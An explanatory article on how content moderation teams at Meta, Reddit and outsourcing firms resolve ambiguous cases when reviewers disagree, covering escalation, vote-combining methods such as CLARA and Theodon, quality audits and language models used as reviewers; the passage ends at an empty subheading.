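# How trust and safety teams decide ambiguous cases when reviewers disagree

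## What reviewers decide and how their judgments come to differ

Trust and safety is the work of protecting people who use an online service from harmful and unwanted experiences. Staff and contractors write and enforce a company's rules on what users may do. At a social media company they judge posts, videos and accounts; at an AI company they also judge conversations between users and a chatbot. According to *Content Moderation Simulation*, training material from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the field's trade association, the work began with removing bad content and has grown to include writing policy for whole products and building the tools that enforce it.

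Some decisions are routine. Few people argue over spam, and software can recognise a known image of child abuse by matching it against a database. Other cases are ambiguous, meaning the known facts and written rules do not settle them, and two reviewers may reach different conclusions about the same post. The company still has to decide what to do with the post, and one option is to leave it alone.

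### From a flag to a decision

Suppose a user posts a photograph of a town hall with the caption "someone should burn this place down". Software may flag the post before anyone complains, usually with a classifier, a model that predicts whether a post breaks a rule. The Stanford primer *Automated Content Moderation* explains that a classifier's performance depends heavily on tradeoffs the platform makes in designing and deploying it. If software does not flag the post, the platform waits for another user to report it. TSPA calls these two routes proactive and reactive enforcement, and notes that private messaging services rely more on reactive enforcement because their users do not expect anyone to scan what they write.

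The post then reaches a frontline reviewer, often a contractor at an outside firm, who compares it with the written policy and chooses an action. If the reviewer can't tell whether the caption is a threat or a complaint about a parking fine, the case may go to a specialist. TSPA's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams* describes specialists as company employees who know a particular market or have investigative experience. They handle tens or hundreds of cases, while frontline teams handle thousands, and they often have access to more information. For example, a specialist might look through the account and find a week of photographs of the building's back doors.

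The difficulty may instead lie in the rule. For example, it may be unclear whether a ban on threats covers "someone should". The policy team, which writes the rules and interprets them in hard cases, decides such questions. Occasionally an executive decides, for example because the user is an election candidate and removal would make the news. Companies arrange these levels of authority differently, and most posts never get past the first level.

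A decision at a high level can also settle many later cases without further review. After the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024, experts at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, examined one video of the attack and the company removed it. According to the Oversight Board, the outside body Meta set up to review its decisions, Meta then added the video to a bank of known content, and its software automatically removed two more posts that matched.

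Reviewers can leave a post alone, put a label or warning screen on it, make it harder to find, or delete it. They can also suspend the user or ban them permanently. TSPA describes a referral, in which the company reports something to the police on its own initiative, as the most serious action a platform can take. It associates referrals with imminent suicide, planned murder, terrorism and child abuse, among other things. Two reviewers can therefore agree that the town hall post breaks the rules but disagree about whether to delete it or report it to the police.

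At Meta, the largest company, the frontline reviewer is increasingly a language model. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that such models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests that year, according to a summary in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta aimed to give AI more than 90% of the review workload for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Meta (2026) had said in March that people would keep "a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against account bans and reports to law enforcement. Four months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users could often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though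 "a key role" is vague enough that Meta could defend it even if no person read most appeals.

### What counts as an error

A false positive is an action the company should not have taken, and a false negative is a failure to act when it should have. If the town hall caption was a joke, banning its author is a false positive; if the author was planning arson, leaving the post alone is a false negative. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* adds two categories. In a "wrong selection", the reviewer is right to act but takes the wrong action or cites the wrong policy. In a "technical error", the decision is correct given the information available, but something else, such as a bug or a missing part of the post, spoils the result. The harm varies widely within each category. TSPA compares banning a user who has been inactive for years with banning a major company that depends on the platform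 every day.

To find errors, companies commonly have someone review a sample of decisions again. They can also slip cases with known answers into the ordinary queue and check how reviewers decide them. Both methods work well when a case has a right answer. In an ambiguous case, the second reviewer's answer is another judgment, and if auditors treat it as correct, they will count a reasonable disagreement as the first reviewer's mistake. Any company's accuracy figures therefore partly measure agreement with whoever did the checking.

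### Mistakes and missing facts

The simplest explanation for a split judgment is that someone made a mistake. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in News Reporting* describes one such case. In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in India reported on Facebook that the Taliban's spokesman had announced the reopening of schools and colleges for women and girls. Meta removed the post as praise of a terrorist organisation and put a strike on the page administrator's account. On appeal, a second reviewer agreed with the removal. But Meta's rules allowed reporting on such organisations, and the company restored the post after the Board took up the case.

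A mistake like this should be corrected by restoring the post, canceling the penalty and showing the reviewers what they missed. Meta had a system for catching wrongful removals, and the post entered its queue. But fewer than fifty Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on that system at the time, and nobody reviewed the post.

It is less certain that the reviewers were to blame. They made the same mistake separately, so the instructions deserve at least as much suspicion as the reviewers. Meta could not explain why both had gone wrong because it did not require moderators to record reasons beyond the category of violation, according to the case record in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. The Oversight Board thought their reading understandable, given how broadly the internal guidance defined "praise", and criticised the company for not making clear how the ban and the exception related.

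Reviewers can also differ because they have seen different things. In January 2025 an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem spread over eight images, attacking the government's policies and the apathy of people who would not protest. The second image contained two slurs, for gay men and trans women. Meta's software flagged only that image and sent it to a reviewer, who could not see the other seven and removed it under the rule on hateful conduct. A second reviewer upheld the removal. Meta's policy experts later read the whole poem and reversed the decision because the poem used the slurs to condemn prejudice. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* calls it "virtually impossible" for a reviewer to have reached that conclusion from the single image.

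More reviewers would not have helped here, because they would all have seen the same fragment. The remedy is investigation or, in this case, a screen that shows the whole post, as the Board recommended. Missing context is not always so easy to supply, because privacy and legal requirements can keep relevant facts from the first reviewer. TSPA points out that an outside contractor may be able to judge one reported message but have no access to the rest of the inbox, even when the question is whether the sender is a child sex offender.

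Meta generally tells its frontline reviewers not to infer a user's intent unless the content makes it clear because, it says, guessing "invites subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". The Board concluded that this instruction alone would have led reviewers to the wrong decision on the poem, even with all eight images on the screen.

### A gap in the rules

Sometimes all the reviewers have the facts and read the rule correctly, but the rule doesn't settle the case. *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death*, a BuzzFeed News investigation based on leaked policy documents and interviews with moderators, describes such a case among contractors who reviewed Facebook posts for the outsourcing firm Cognizant.

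When the US senator John McCain died of a brain tumour in 2018, aged 81, users posted memes that mocked his illness and death. Facebook's policy treated mockery of a "premature" death differently from mockery of other deaths, but moderators had no definition of "premature". One moderator who worked on appeals remembered a debate about whether a man who had outlived the average American man could die prematurely. Another thought that colleagues were treating every death as premature, and said they had done the same for the singer Aretha Franklin, who died at 76. A separate rule against mocking people with serious illnesses added to the confusion. The satirical paper The Onion ran a headline about President Trump giving the tumour a medal, and moderators marked it as cruel.

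According to the moderators, Cognizant's managers asked Facebook what "premature" meant only after McCain's televised funeral. A few months later Facebook added a definition to the policy: "Death caused by external forces (e.g. accidents, murders, suicide, etc.)." Under it, users could mock McCain for dying but not for having cancer. The definition ended the argument about age by making the cause of death the test. It fits the ordinary meaning of "premature" oddly, since read literally it implies that a twenty-year-old who dies of leukaemia has not died prematurely. But reviewers in different offices could now apply it and get the same result.

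When a policy has a gap, answering a single case is a poor substitute for writing a new rule. Two months before McCain's death, the same contractors had asked how to treat posts mocking the rapper XXXTentacion, who was shot dead while awaiting trial on domestic violence charges. Their team leaders told them to mark mockery as cruel, which blurred the image and sent the user a warning. Facebook then told them the opposite, saying he was a "violent criminal". The written exemption covered people convicted of violent or sexual crimes, but no court had convicted him. BuzzFeed News quotes a former moderator who said the team overcorrected so far that it allowed cruel jokes about murder in general, as long as XXXTentacion was the punchline.

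Faster communication would have spared the moderators some of this. Tarleton Gillespie, a Microsoft researcher who studies content moderation, doubted that it would be enough. He told BuzzFeed News that the policies "aren't clear at the top" either, and that users keep producing things nobody planned for.

### A conflict of values

In January 2023 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, told political opponents to choose between the legal system and "a bat" in a speech of an hour and 41 minutes, streamed live on Facebook. Users reported the video, and two reviewers found no violation. Meta's policy and subject matter experts, who received the case at the same time, found that the speech broke the rule against threats of violence. They left it up under the "newsworthiness allowance", an exception for content whose public interest outweighs the risk of harm. The Oversight Board agreed that the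 speech broke the rule but rejected the exception, and ordered Meta to take the video down.

The first disagreement, between the reviewers and the experts, may have been a simple mistake. The speech was long, and the Board recommended better tools for reviewing long videos. The second was different because Meta's experts and the Board had the same recording and both thought it contained threats. Meta had referred the case to the Board as a hard balance between two of its stated values, "Safety" and "Voice". One could argue that citizens need to hear a ruler's threats to judge the ruler. The Board answered that Hun Sen's reach on Facebook spread the intimidation, and that a government that suppresses the independent press makes its own statements more newsworthy and should not benefit from that.

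A company cannot work out how much weight to give each consideration by learning more about the video. Someone with the authority to decide has to do so, and preferably explain why. Michael Ong, a trust and safety practitioner, argues that naming the competing values first leads to a better argument. In *Mapping the Ethical Dimensions of Trust & Safety Work*, he writes that teams that cannot do this end up "mistaking a values conflict for a factual one". They might, for example, send a case back for more investigation when the investigators have already found everything there is to find.

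Platforms can sometimes keep disputed content up behind a warning screen. Meta took down a graphic video of a civilian victim of violence in Sudan, then restored it with a warning screen under its newsworthiness allowance because the video had value as a record of human rights violations. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Graphic Video*, Meta said it had removed the video "in error". But the allowance exists for content that breaks the rules, so the first reviewer appears to have applied the rule as written. Meta's senior staff reversed the outcome by ranking the video's value as a record above the value the rule protects.

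### How outsiders know any of this

Companies do this work in private, and every source on it has a weakness. Leaked documents are usually genuine, but they record what a company told reviewers to do at one time, which may not match what reviewers did or what the company tells them now. Interviews with moderators reveal more about what reviewers do. Most of the moderators who spoke to BuzzFeed News did so anonymously, for fear of retaliation, and one said that most people at that level could not tell whether an instruction came from Facebook or from someone at Cognizant, the contractor. A moderator's account of "Facebook's rule" may therefore describe the contractor's interpretation of it.

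Moderators and the company also contradict each other. After the actor Burt Reynolds died in 2018, fans posted his nude magazine centrefold and Facebook took the posts down. Facebook told the press that automatic nudity detection had made a mistake. The moderators said they had been deleting the picture by hand, as the rules required, and that they learned of an exception four days after Facebook's statement. Both accounts could be true if automatic detection removed some copies and moderators removed others.

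Memoirs and testimony by former employees can describe meetings that no moderator attends, but these employees saw only part of the company, and some left on bad terms. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose internal messages that nobody meant to publish, but the opening complaint gives only one side's case, and lawyers choose which messages to quote.

Company statements have the opposite bias. Meta says that in early tests its newer AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, but it does not say who decided what counted as a mistake. Meta has also built a new measure of enforcement precision and reviewer effectiveness, but it had not yet shared the data with the Oversight Board when the Board wrote about the measure in 2026.

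The Board's decisions are the fullest public accounts of individual split judgments. Meta's *Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister*, for instance, mentions only an "initial review" and an "additional review" in the early history of the Hun Sen case, whereas the Board gives the number of reviewers and reports the parallel referral to experts. But the Board picks cases because they are difficult or important, so its decisions cannot show how often reviewers disagree over ordinary posts. The Board also depends on Meta for information. In the case of the Argentine poem, Meta answered the Board's questions about when reviewers can see every image in a post but refused to let it publish the answers.

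## How often reviewers disagree and how their votes are combined

Reddit has an unusually detailed public record of split judgments. Volunteers moderate its communities, or subreddits, and some subreddits publish a log of every removal and approval. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed five years of logs from 24 subreddits, covering about 4.3 million actions on 3.7 million comments. It counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on it, such as one removing a comment and another restoring it. The moderators included bots, which made up 67 of the 850 accounts and took 44% of the actions.

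Disputed cases accounted for 13.54% of the actions. The researchers describe this as one case in seven, which overstates the share of cases that were disputed. A disputed case contains at least two actions, so the 578,251 actions in disputed cases came from at most about 289,000 comments, or 8% of the total.

Even the 8% figure doesn't measure how often two people would disagree if both judged the same comment. Most comments drew a single action, and a second moderator stepped in only if they happened to see the comment and cared enough to change the outcome. When nobody stepped in, the other moderators may have agreed with the first action or never seen the comment.

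A company can get a better estimate by having a second person check a random sample of decisions. Newton (2019), in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, reported that auditors at a Facebook contractor's office in Phoenix, Arizona, agreed with about 92% of the decisions they checked. The remaining 8% or so matches the Reddit figure, but probably by coincidence. The auditors also marked a moderator wrong for removing the right post for the wrong reason, which a Reddit log would not show as a dispute.

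### What the Reddit moderators disputed

In most of the disputes, a human reversed a bot's decision. In 87% of disputed sequences a bot acted first and a human acted last, and in 93% of those the human approved something that the bot had just removed. The bots often used lists of forbidden words. One removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for a banned topic, transgender issues, matched the letters "tren". Another removed a joke about body fat because its author had called himself a "europoor", a word on a racism filter. These were plain mistakes by the bots and hardly disagreements about the rules.

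The exact share is uncertain because Alipour and colleagues also report that bots took part in only 46% of disputes. The lower figure counts actions and the higher one seems to count cases, but both can be right only if the average dispute among humans involved about fourteen times as many actions as the average dispute with a bot, which is hard to believe. It is safer to conclude that humans often restored what bots removed than to rely on either number.

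Moderators left a readable reason for only about 594,000 of the comments. Among these, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and "brigading", in which users of one subreddit descend on another to disrupt it, were also more common in disputes. Suicide accounted for 1.5% of disputed cases and almost no undisputed ones. Moderators seldom disagreed about formatting rules, such as a minimum comment length. Unlike trolling, breaches of these rules can be identified without judging what the author meant.

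The researchers also sorted the disputed comments by topic and found that many were complaints about moderators and their rules. In these cases, the moderators were deciding whether to remove criticism of themselves, which gives them a reason to disagree that has little to do with the comment's wording.

In 11,587 pairs of actions, one human moderator reversed another's decision, and the moderator who reversed it had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign that experts correct less experienced colleagues, but the evidence is thin. The moderators' starting dates ranged over more than thirteen years, so 51 days is a small gap, and the researchers could find dates for only 60% of the human moderators. They also treated the last action in each case as the correct one, so the data can't show whether the longer-serving moderators judged better.

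The figures may not apply to a company. The subreddits chose to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. The data stop in November 2022. The logs also leave out private discussion, so two moderators who disagreed at first and then agreed to remove a comment would appear to have agreed all along.

### A vote of two to one

The simplest way to settle a split judgment is to ask an odd number of reviewers and go with the majority. How much confidence a two-to-one vote deserves depends on what share of the posts in the queue break the rules.

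Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts break the rules, and three reviewers judge each post independently, each with an 80% chance of being right. The chance that exactly two reviewers are right about a post that breaks the rules is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4%, so about 38 of the 100 receive a vote of two to one for "violation". The chance that exactly two are wrong about a harmless post is only 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 9.6%, but there are 900 harmless posts, so about 86 of them receive the same vote. A post with that vote therefore has only a 31% chance of being a violation. If half of the posts broke the rules, the chance would be 80%.

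The lone dissenter cancels one of the two votes for "violation", so the split panel tells the company exactly as much as a single reviewer who voted that way. A unanimous panel tells it far more:

| Share of posts that break the rules | Chance of a violation after a 2–1 vote | Chance of a violation after a 3–0 vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 98% |
| 10% | 31% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 6% |

The last row is realistic for a random sample of everything on a platform. At Meta, violations often make up less than 0.1% of content (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, 2022). Flagged posts break the rules more often, but how much more depends on who or what flagged them. Chris Gray, who reviewed Facebook posts in Dublin for the contractor CPL, recalled users reporting pictures of puppies because they objected to the sale of animals (This is HCD podcast, *Chris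 Gray ‘Dealing with PTSD’*, 2020). A two-to-one vote should count for less in a queue full of such reports than in one filled by a good classifier. Whether a 31% chance justifies removing a post depends on the company's action threshold.

The arithmetic also holds only if reviewers make mistakes independently. The two who removed the Argentine poem did not make theirs independently, and a decision based on three votes like theirs is little more reliable than a decision based on one.

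Votes can also lose their independence if a later reviewer sees an earlier reviewer's decision. In *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) propose testing for this by showing the earlier decision to one group of reviewers and hiding it from another. Where a company can't run such an experiment, they suggest comparing two groups' results before and after one of them changes its procedure. The three worked at Google, but their paper describes the methods without reporting the results of Google's use of them.

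### Weighting reviewers by their records

A company with a history of votes can drop the assumption that every reviewer is right equally often. But to measure how often each reviewer is right, it needs to know the right answers, which it can't find without reliable reviewers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this problem for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the truth.

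Their method estimates the answers and the error rates together. Liu and Wang (2012) set out the steps in *TrueLabel + Confusions*. The calculation starts from a rough guess that every reviewer is usually right, and uses it to estimate the probability that each post breaks the rules. It then uses those probabilities as provisional answers to estimate how often each reviewer errs and how common violations are. The new error rates give better probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

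For a single post with a yes-or-no answer, the first step is

$$P(\text{violation}\mid\text{votes})=\frac{\pi\,a_1a_2a_3}{\pi\,a_1a_2a_3+(1-\pi)\,b_1b_2b_3}$$

where π is the share of posts that break the rules, each *a* is the chance that a reviewer would vote as they did if the post broke the rules, and each *b* is the chance that they would vote that way if it did not. With π at 10% and three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives the 31% found above.

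Suppose the dissenter is known to be lenient, catching only 40% of violations but wrongly flagging only 2% of harmless posts. This reviewer's vote of "no violation" is weak evidence, because they often vote the same way on posts that do break the rules. With the same votes as before, the chance that the post is a violation rises from 31% to 52%, which slightly favours removal.

The method needs plenty of data. In simulations by Liu and Wang, it recovered the true answers better than the other methods tested when it had thousands of items to learn from, but its accuracy dropped quickly with fewer items because it had to estimate separate error rates for every reviewer from very few votes. They proposed a compromise that pulls each reviewer's estimated error rates towards a common starting assumption unless the data justify departing from it.

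They also tested the methods on real ratings from a search engine, where 148 judges had scored how well 48 web pages matched a query. To their surprise, simple majority voting did almost as well as their own method. They thought this was probably because these judges were well trained and knew that someone was monitoring them, so they agreed with one another more than anonymous online workers do.

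Facebook built a system on the same principle. *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company used it to measure how common violations were, assess reviewers and decide which posts needed another opinion. The system takes the reviewers' votes and, where available, a classifier's score for the post, which it treats as one more reviewer's vote. It then estimates the correct label for each post, how certain that label is, and how often each reviewer makes each kind of mistake.

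Facebook saved work by asking for another review only when CLARA's result was not certain enough after the first votes. In the running example, two votes of "no violation" leave less than a 1% chance that the post breaks the rules, so a third review would be a waste of time. The chance is 64% after two votes of "violation", so the company may well want a third review.

According to the company's own account, *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020), CLARA in the best case saved 20% of reviews in production compared with majority voting. The paper's curve of accuracy against the number of reviews comes from a simulation with invented right answers and mistakes.

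CLARA gave each reviewer the same error rates for every kind of post. Its designers acknowledged that people make more mistakes on difficult posts, and the classifier's score helps indicate how difficult a post is. Meta's later system, Theodon, therefore lets each reviewer's accuracy vary with the score. It fits two curves for each reviewer, one for the share of violations they catch and one for the share of harmless posts they correctly pass. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can follow almost any smooth shape and gives wider margins of error where there are few votes. This suits Meta's data, where each item typically gets three labels or fewer, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

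The researchers tested Theodon in two ways. First, they simulated posts and reviewers using patterns from two real applications at Meta, so they knew the right answers and could check whether the system recovered them. A simpler method that also let accuracy change with the score made similar average errors, but Theodon was better at estimating how uncertain its own results were. Second, they used public data in which online workers had labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and songs by genre.

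The score in these tests measures how well a method ranks items, with 1 as the best possible. With three labels for each film-review sentence, majority voting scored 0.893, a version of Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.928 and Theodon scored 0.965. The classifier alone scored 0.921, higher than the majority vote of three people, but this comparison is a little unfair to the people because a majority vote yields only a yes or a no and can't rank one positive sentence above another. The researchers put Theodon's improvement over the best earlier methods at 1% to 4%, but they did not measure it on disputed Facebook posts.

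In 2022, Meta was using Theodon in production to estimate how common violations were, correct the classifier's scores and monitor reviewers' accuracy. The paper does not describe Meta using it to decide what happened to individual posts. Both systems predate Meta's switch to language models for much of its frontline review, so the company may combine votes differently now.

### When there is no right answer

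CLARA and Theodon assume that every post has a true label, which reviewers see more or less clearly. Some tasks fit this assumption, since a sentence from a film review is usually positive or negative, and a patient either has a symptom or doesn't. But before Facebook defined a "premature" death, a joke about John McCain's death had no true label, so reviewers' disagreement about it didn't come from some seeing the label less clearly than others.

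The formula would still turn a lasting division of opinion into near certainty. Suppose 100 reviewers judged the McCain joke, and 60 called it a violation and 40 did not. If the company assumes that each reviewer is right 80% of the time and errs independently, the 40 dissenting votes cancel 40 of the votes against the post, leaving 20. Each of those 20 multiplies the odds of a violation by four, which makes the odds about a trillion to one. If the dissenters keep reading such jokes the same way, their estimated accuracy also falls, and their votes count for less on the next case.

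One defence is that a "true label" is whatever the policy team would decide. The search engine in Liu and Wang's study used roughly this approach, taking its right answers from a "super-judge", a person who supposedly understood the guidelines best. A company has good reason to want such a standard. Gray, a critic of Facebook's system, told This is HCD that there is no point in moderating content if one person deletes a post and the next leaves up the same thing. But under this standard, a reviewer's "accuracy" is only agreement with the person in charge.

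Companies can check where the assumption is in trouble by looking at each question separately. Yang and colleagues did this with artificial data in which three reviewers answered nine questions about each of 1,528 products. They used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how far reviewers agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar p-\bar p_e}{1-\bar p_e}$$

Here *p̄* is the observed rate of agreement and *p̄ₑ* is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.65 on the first question but only 0.09 on the third. Since the same people answered both, it makes sense to suspect the third question before the reviewers. Kappa doesn't show whether that question is badly worded or whether people hold different values about it. To find out, a company has to ask the reviewers why they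 answered as they did.

Another approach is to keep the disagreement in the training data. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) compares ways of preparing labels to train a classifier. Training on the estimated probability of each answer worked better than drawing an answer at random according to those probabilities, which in turn worked better than taking the majority's answer. If a post has an estimated 60% chance of being a violation, labeling it simply "violation" trains the classifier to be more confident than the estimate supports.

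Keeping the probabilities also reveals differences that a majority hides. *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise*, a university lecture (Zhao, 2026), describes a case in which 70% of a human crowd think that a text opposes something and a language model gives the same answer a probability of 80%. The top answer is "oppose" for both, but 20% of the crowd chose "support", while the model gave that answer a probability of only 10%.

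Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets a company choose whose judgments count when labellers disagree. A model is trained to predict how each labeller in a large group would judge a post. The company then chooses the makeup of a jury, and the system predicts how that jury would vote. For a post containing a slur for gay men, for instance, a company could specify that half of the jurors be gay men and see whether the result changes.

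Someone still needs the authority to choose the jury, and a different jury may give a different verdict. But that choice is at least visible, whereas in an ordinary majority vote the jury is whoever the contractor happened to hire. The weakness is that the jurors' votes are predictions of how real people would react to a post they have never seen, and those predictions could easily be wrong for a new kind of joke. Whatever method the company uses, it still has to decide whether to act on the post.

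### Language models as reviewers

Alipour and colleagues also asked six language models to judge 24,000 cases from the Reddit logs. Each model received one comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. Half of the cases were disputed, and the researchers sampled equal numbers of cases that ended in removal and in approval. They scored the models with macro-F1, which averages performance on the two outcomes. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing on an even split gives about 0.5.

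Llama 70B, the best of the six models, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had handled without dispute and 0.51 on disputes among humans. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.59 and 0.42. Llama did better, at 0.59, on disputes that involved a bot, where the comment was often plainly harmless and a crude filter had caused the dispute.

The researchers conclude that better models may not be enough, because the disputed cases are intrinsically hard. To measure that difficulty, they trained a smaller language model to predict the final action from the text of the comment, and compared its predictions with a guess that ignored the text. If removals and approvals are equally common and the text raises the probability the model gives the final action from 50% to 80%, the comment scores log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.7. If the text lowers that probability to 20%, the score is about −1.3. One comment that the moderators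 had removed, which ended "after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment", scored −2.9.

It's hard to see how anyone could have predicted that removal from those words. The moderators presumably had information about the conversation or the user that the models weren't given. A low score therefore shows that the comment alone contains too little information, not that a model given the whole thread would fail. The score of 0.61 on undisputed cases suggests that missing context was a problem throughout. The six models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Better models with more context might do well on many of these disputes, but they would not settle disputes between moderators who know all the facts and want different rules.

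Language models can also be inconsistent, because their scores can depend on how the instructions are worded. When the researchers tried eleven wordings, the scores of Qwen 7B, a small model, varied more than twice as much as those of the larger Qwen 32B. A company that changes a sentence in its prompt may therefore change which posts it removes without changing any rule.

Three copies of one model, working from the same prompt and the same fragment of a conversation, are likely to make the same mistakes, so a unanimous vote among them is much weaker evidence than the 88% in the table above suggests. A company could instead treat the model as one reviewer among several and estimate its error rates, as CLARA did with classifier scores. Zhao's lecture covers such mixed groups of people and models, and the use of language models to help settle disagreements between people.

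### How audits score reviewers

Most decisions go to a single frontline reviewer rather than a panel, and the company uses a quality audit to assess that reviewer. In Phoenix, a moderator whom Newton calls Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week, and Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of them. A quality assurance worker, who earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel, judged those posts again. Full-time Facebook employees then checked some of the auditor's decisions.

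The target was 95%, and Newton reported that the site had never met it for a sustained period. Business Insider reported that a Facebook moderation site in Tampa, Florida, had a target of 98% and averaged around 92%. Gray's target in Dublin was also 98%.

Such a small sample makes a weekly score partly a matter of luck. If an auditor would agree with exactly 95% of a reviewer's decisions, the reviewer's score on a random weekly sample of 50 would still fall below 95% nearly half the time. Newton's sources said that scoring below the target put their jobs at risk.

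Whether a reviewer meets an accuracy target depends on the difficult cases. Gray guessed that about 90% of his decisions were easy and took a few seconds. If he got all of those right, he had to match the auditor on four out of five of the rest to reach a 98% target. He chose from about a hundred options, ranked in a fixed order of priority, and deleting a post for nudity when it was really an attempt to steal passwords counted as an error.

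The rules could also change between the decision and the audit. Gray described deciding a case on a Tuesday, the rule changing on Wednesday, and an auditor marking the decision under the new rule later that week. In Phoenix, moderators received instructions through an internal version of Facebook that did not show posts in chronological order. Six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction was at the top of their feed.

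The search engine that Liu and Wang studied scored its judges on hidden test cases instead, choosing difficult ones to separate good judges from weak ones. TSPA warns that such cases must look exactly like ordinary work, which is hard if reviewers normally examine a user's history. Reviewers may also recognize a test case by its age, since a suicide threat from last year no longer looks urgent.

A moderator in Phoenix could appeal against a mark, and succeeded in "getting the point back" if the auditor relented. Cognizant, the contractor, later required moderators to persuade a subject matter expert before an appeal could reach the auditor. Some moderators took their appeals to Facebook for a final decision, but Newton heard that Facebook did not always get through the backlog before Cognizant fired the moderator.

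Cognizant officially barred moderators from lobbying auditors directly, but they did it anyway. One former auditor, whom Newton calls Randy, said that five or six times in a year, moderators had waited for him in the car park and threatened to beat him up over his rulings. He began bringing a concealed gun to work. Cognizant said it would investigate the safety and management problems Newton reported, and would have acted if it had known about the gun. Randy's experience was extreme, but a 2020 report from New York University's Stern School of Business also found that disputes with quality reviewers took up time and worsened the atmosphere at outsourced sites.

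### Learning to predict the auditor

Gray told This is HCD that when he couldn't decide a case, he posted it in a group chat, where three or four colleagues might give their opinions. Very often they were split. "You just have to pick one", he said. He could also ask in an internal Facebook group, but the answer might not come until the next day, which was too late for that case. Eventually, he said, he became obsessed with finding a decision "that I could justify to an auditor".

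Gray had reasons to present the system in a bad light. CPL had dismissed him, he was suing Facebook over his post-traumatic stress disorder when he gave the interview, and he later published a memoir about the job and the lawsuit, *The Moderator*. But Miguel, who was still in his job, told Newton much the same. He said that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, their decision would count as correct. A Facebook spokeswoman told Newton that the stories he had heard did not reflect most contractors' daily experience.

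When an auditor applies the written rule correctly, trying to predict the auditor gives the reviewer a reason to learn that rule, which is the purpose of an audit. This becomes a problem when the rule doesn't settle the case. Facebook's standards, for example, did not explicitly ban images of erotic asphyxiation. Three former moderators told Newton that a team leader in Phoenix announced his own test, under which a picture of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Reviewers and auditors in the same office could follow that test, agree perfectly and score well, even if nobody at Facebook had approved it. Facebook's checks on the auditors might catch this, but only if such a picture turned up in the sample.

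Scores also give reviewers little reason to report that a rule is unclear. Moderators told Newton that Cognizant's managers discouraged them from taking questions to Facebook. Gray could negotiate with his auditors about a particular decision, but he said he could not discuss rules or training that weren't working. After his team had missed its target for six months, he suggested to a regional manager that the training might be at fault. The manager told him that people who couldn't reach the standard should look for another job. Two weeks later, Gray no longer worked there.

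None of this proves that scoring changes how reviewers vote. A direct test would have the same people judge similar posts with and without a score at stake. If scoring does change their votes, it also weakens the methods for combining them, because reviewers who are all trying to guess the same auditor's answer will agree with one another, and Dawid and Skene's method would rate them all as accurate.

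## How cases move up the escalation ladder

Frontline reviewers can escalate a case, which means passing it to someone with more authority, expertise or information. In *The New Governors* (2018), legal scholar Kate Klonick described how this worked at Facebook, using interviews with moderators and with current and former managers.

### Facebook's three tiers

Facebook numbered its tiers from the top. Tier 3 moderators did most of the daily reviewing, typically in call centres in countries such as India, Ireland and the Philippines. Tier 2 moderators supervised them or specialised in difficult material. Tier 1 was mostly lawyers and policy staff in Texas and California.

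A Tier 3 moderator at Facebook could remove a post, leave it up or send it to Tier 2. To check accuracy, Facebook often gave the same post to several Tier 3 moderators, and if they disagreed, a Tier 2 moderator reassessed it. Moderators could also choose to escalate posts themselves. A former Tier 2 supervisor who worked at Facebook until 2012 told Klonick, "If I had doubts on something, I'd just send it up the chain."

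Some cases skipped the bottom tier. Users who reported a post had to say what was wrong with it, and Facebook sent reports of suicide, terrorism and imminent violence straight to Tier 2. Moderators also had to escalate certain posts, whatever they thought of them. A rulebook leaked from oDesk, an outsourcing firm that reviewed posts for Facebook, listed child nudity, self-harm and credible threats, as well as maps of Kurdistan, burning Turkish flags and all attacks on Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. A burning flag is easy to recognise, so Facebook presumably wanted senior staff to see these posts because they could cause trouble in Turkey, not because moderators might disagree about them.

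The rulebook, oDesk's approximation of Facebook's own rules, treated a threat as credible if it contained three of four details: time, place, method and target. "I'm going to stab Lisa H. at the frat party" has three. A threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve did not count, since nobody could carry it out. Moderators can disagree even when applying a test this mechanical. The caption about burning down the town hall gives a method and a place. If the building also counts as the target, the post has three details and the moderator must escalate it, but if a target has to be a person, it has only two.

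### What sends a case up, and what comes back

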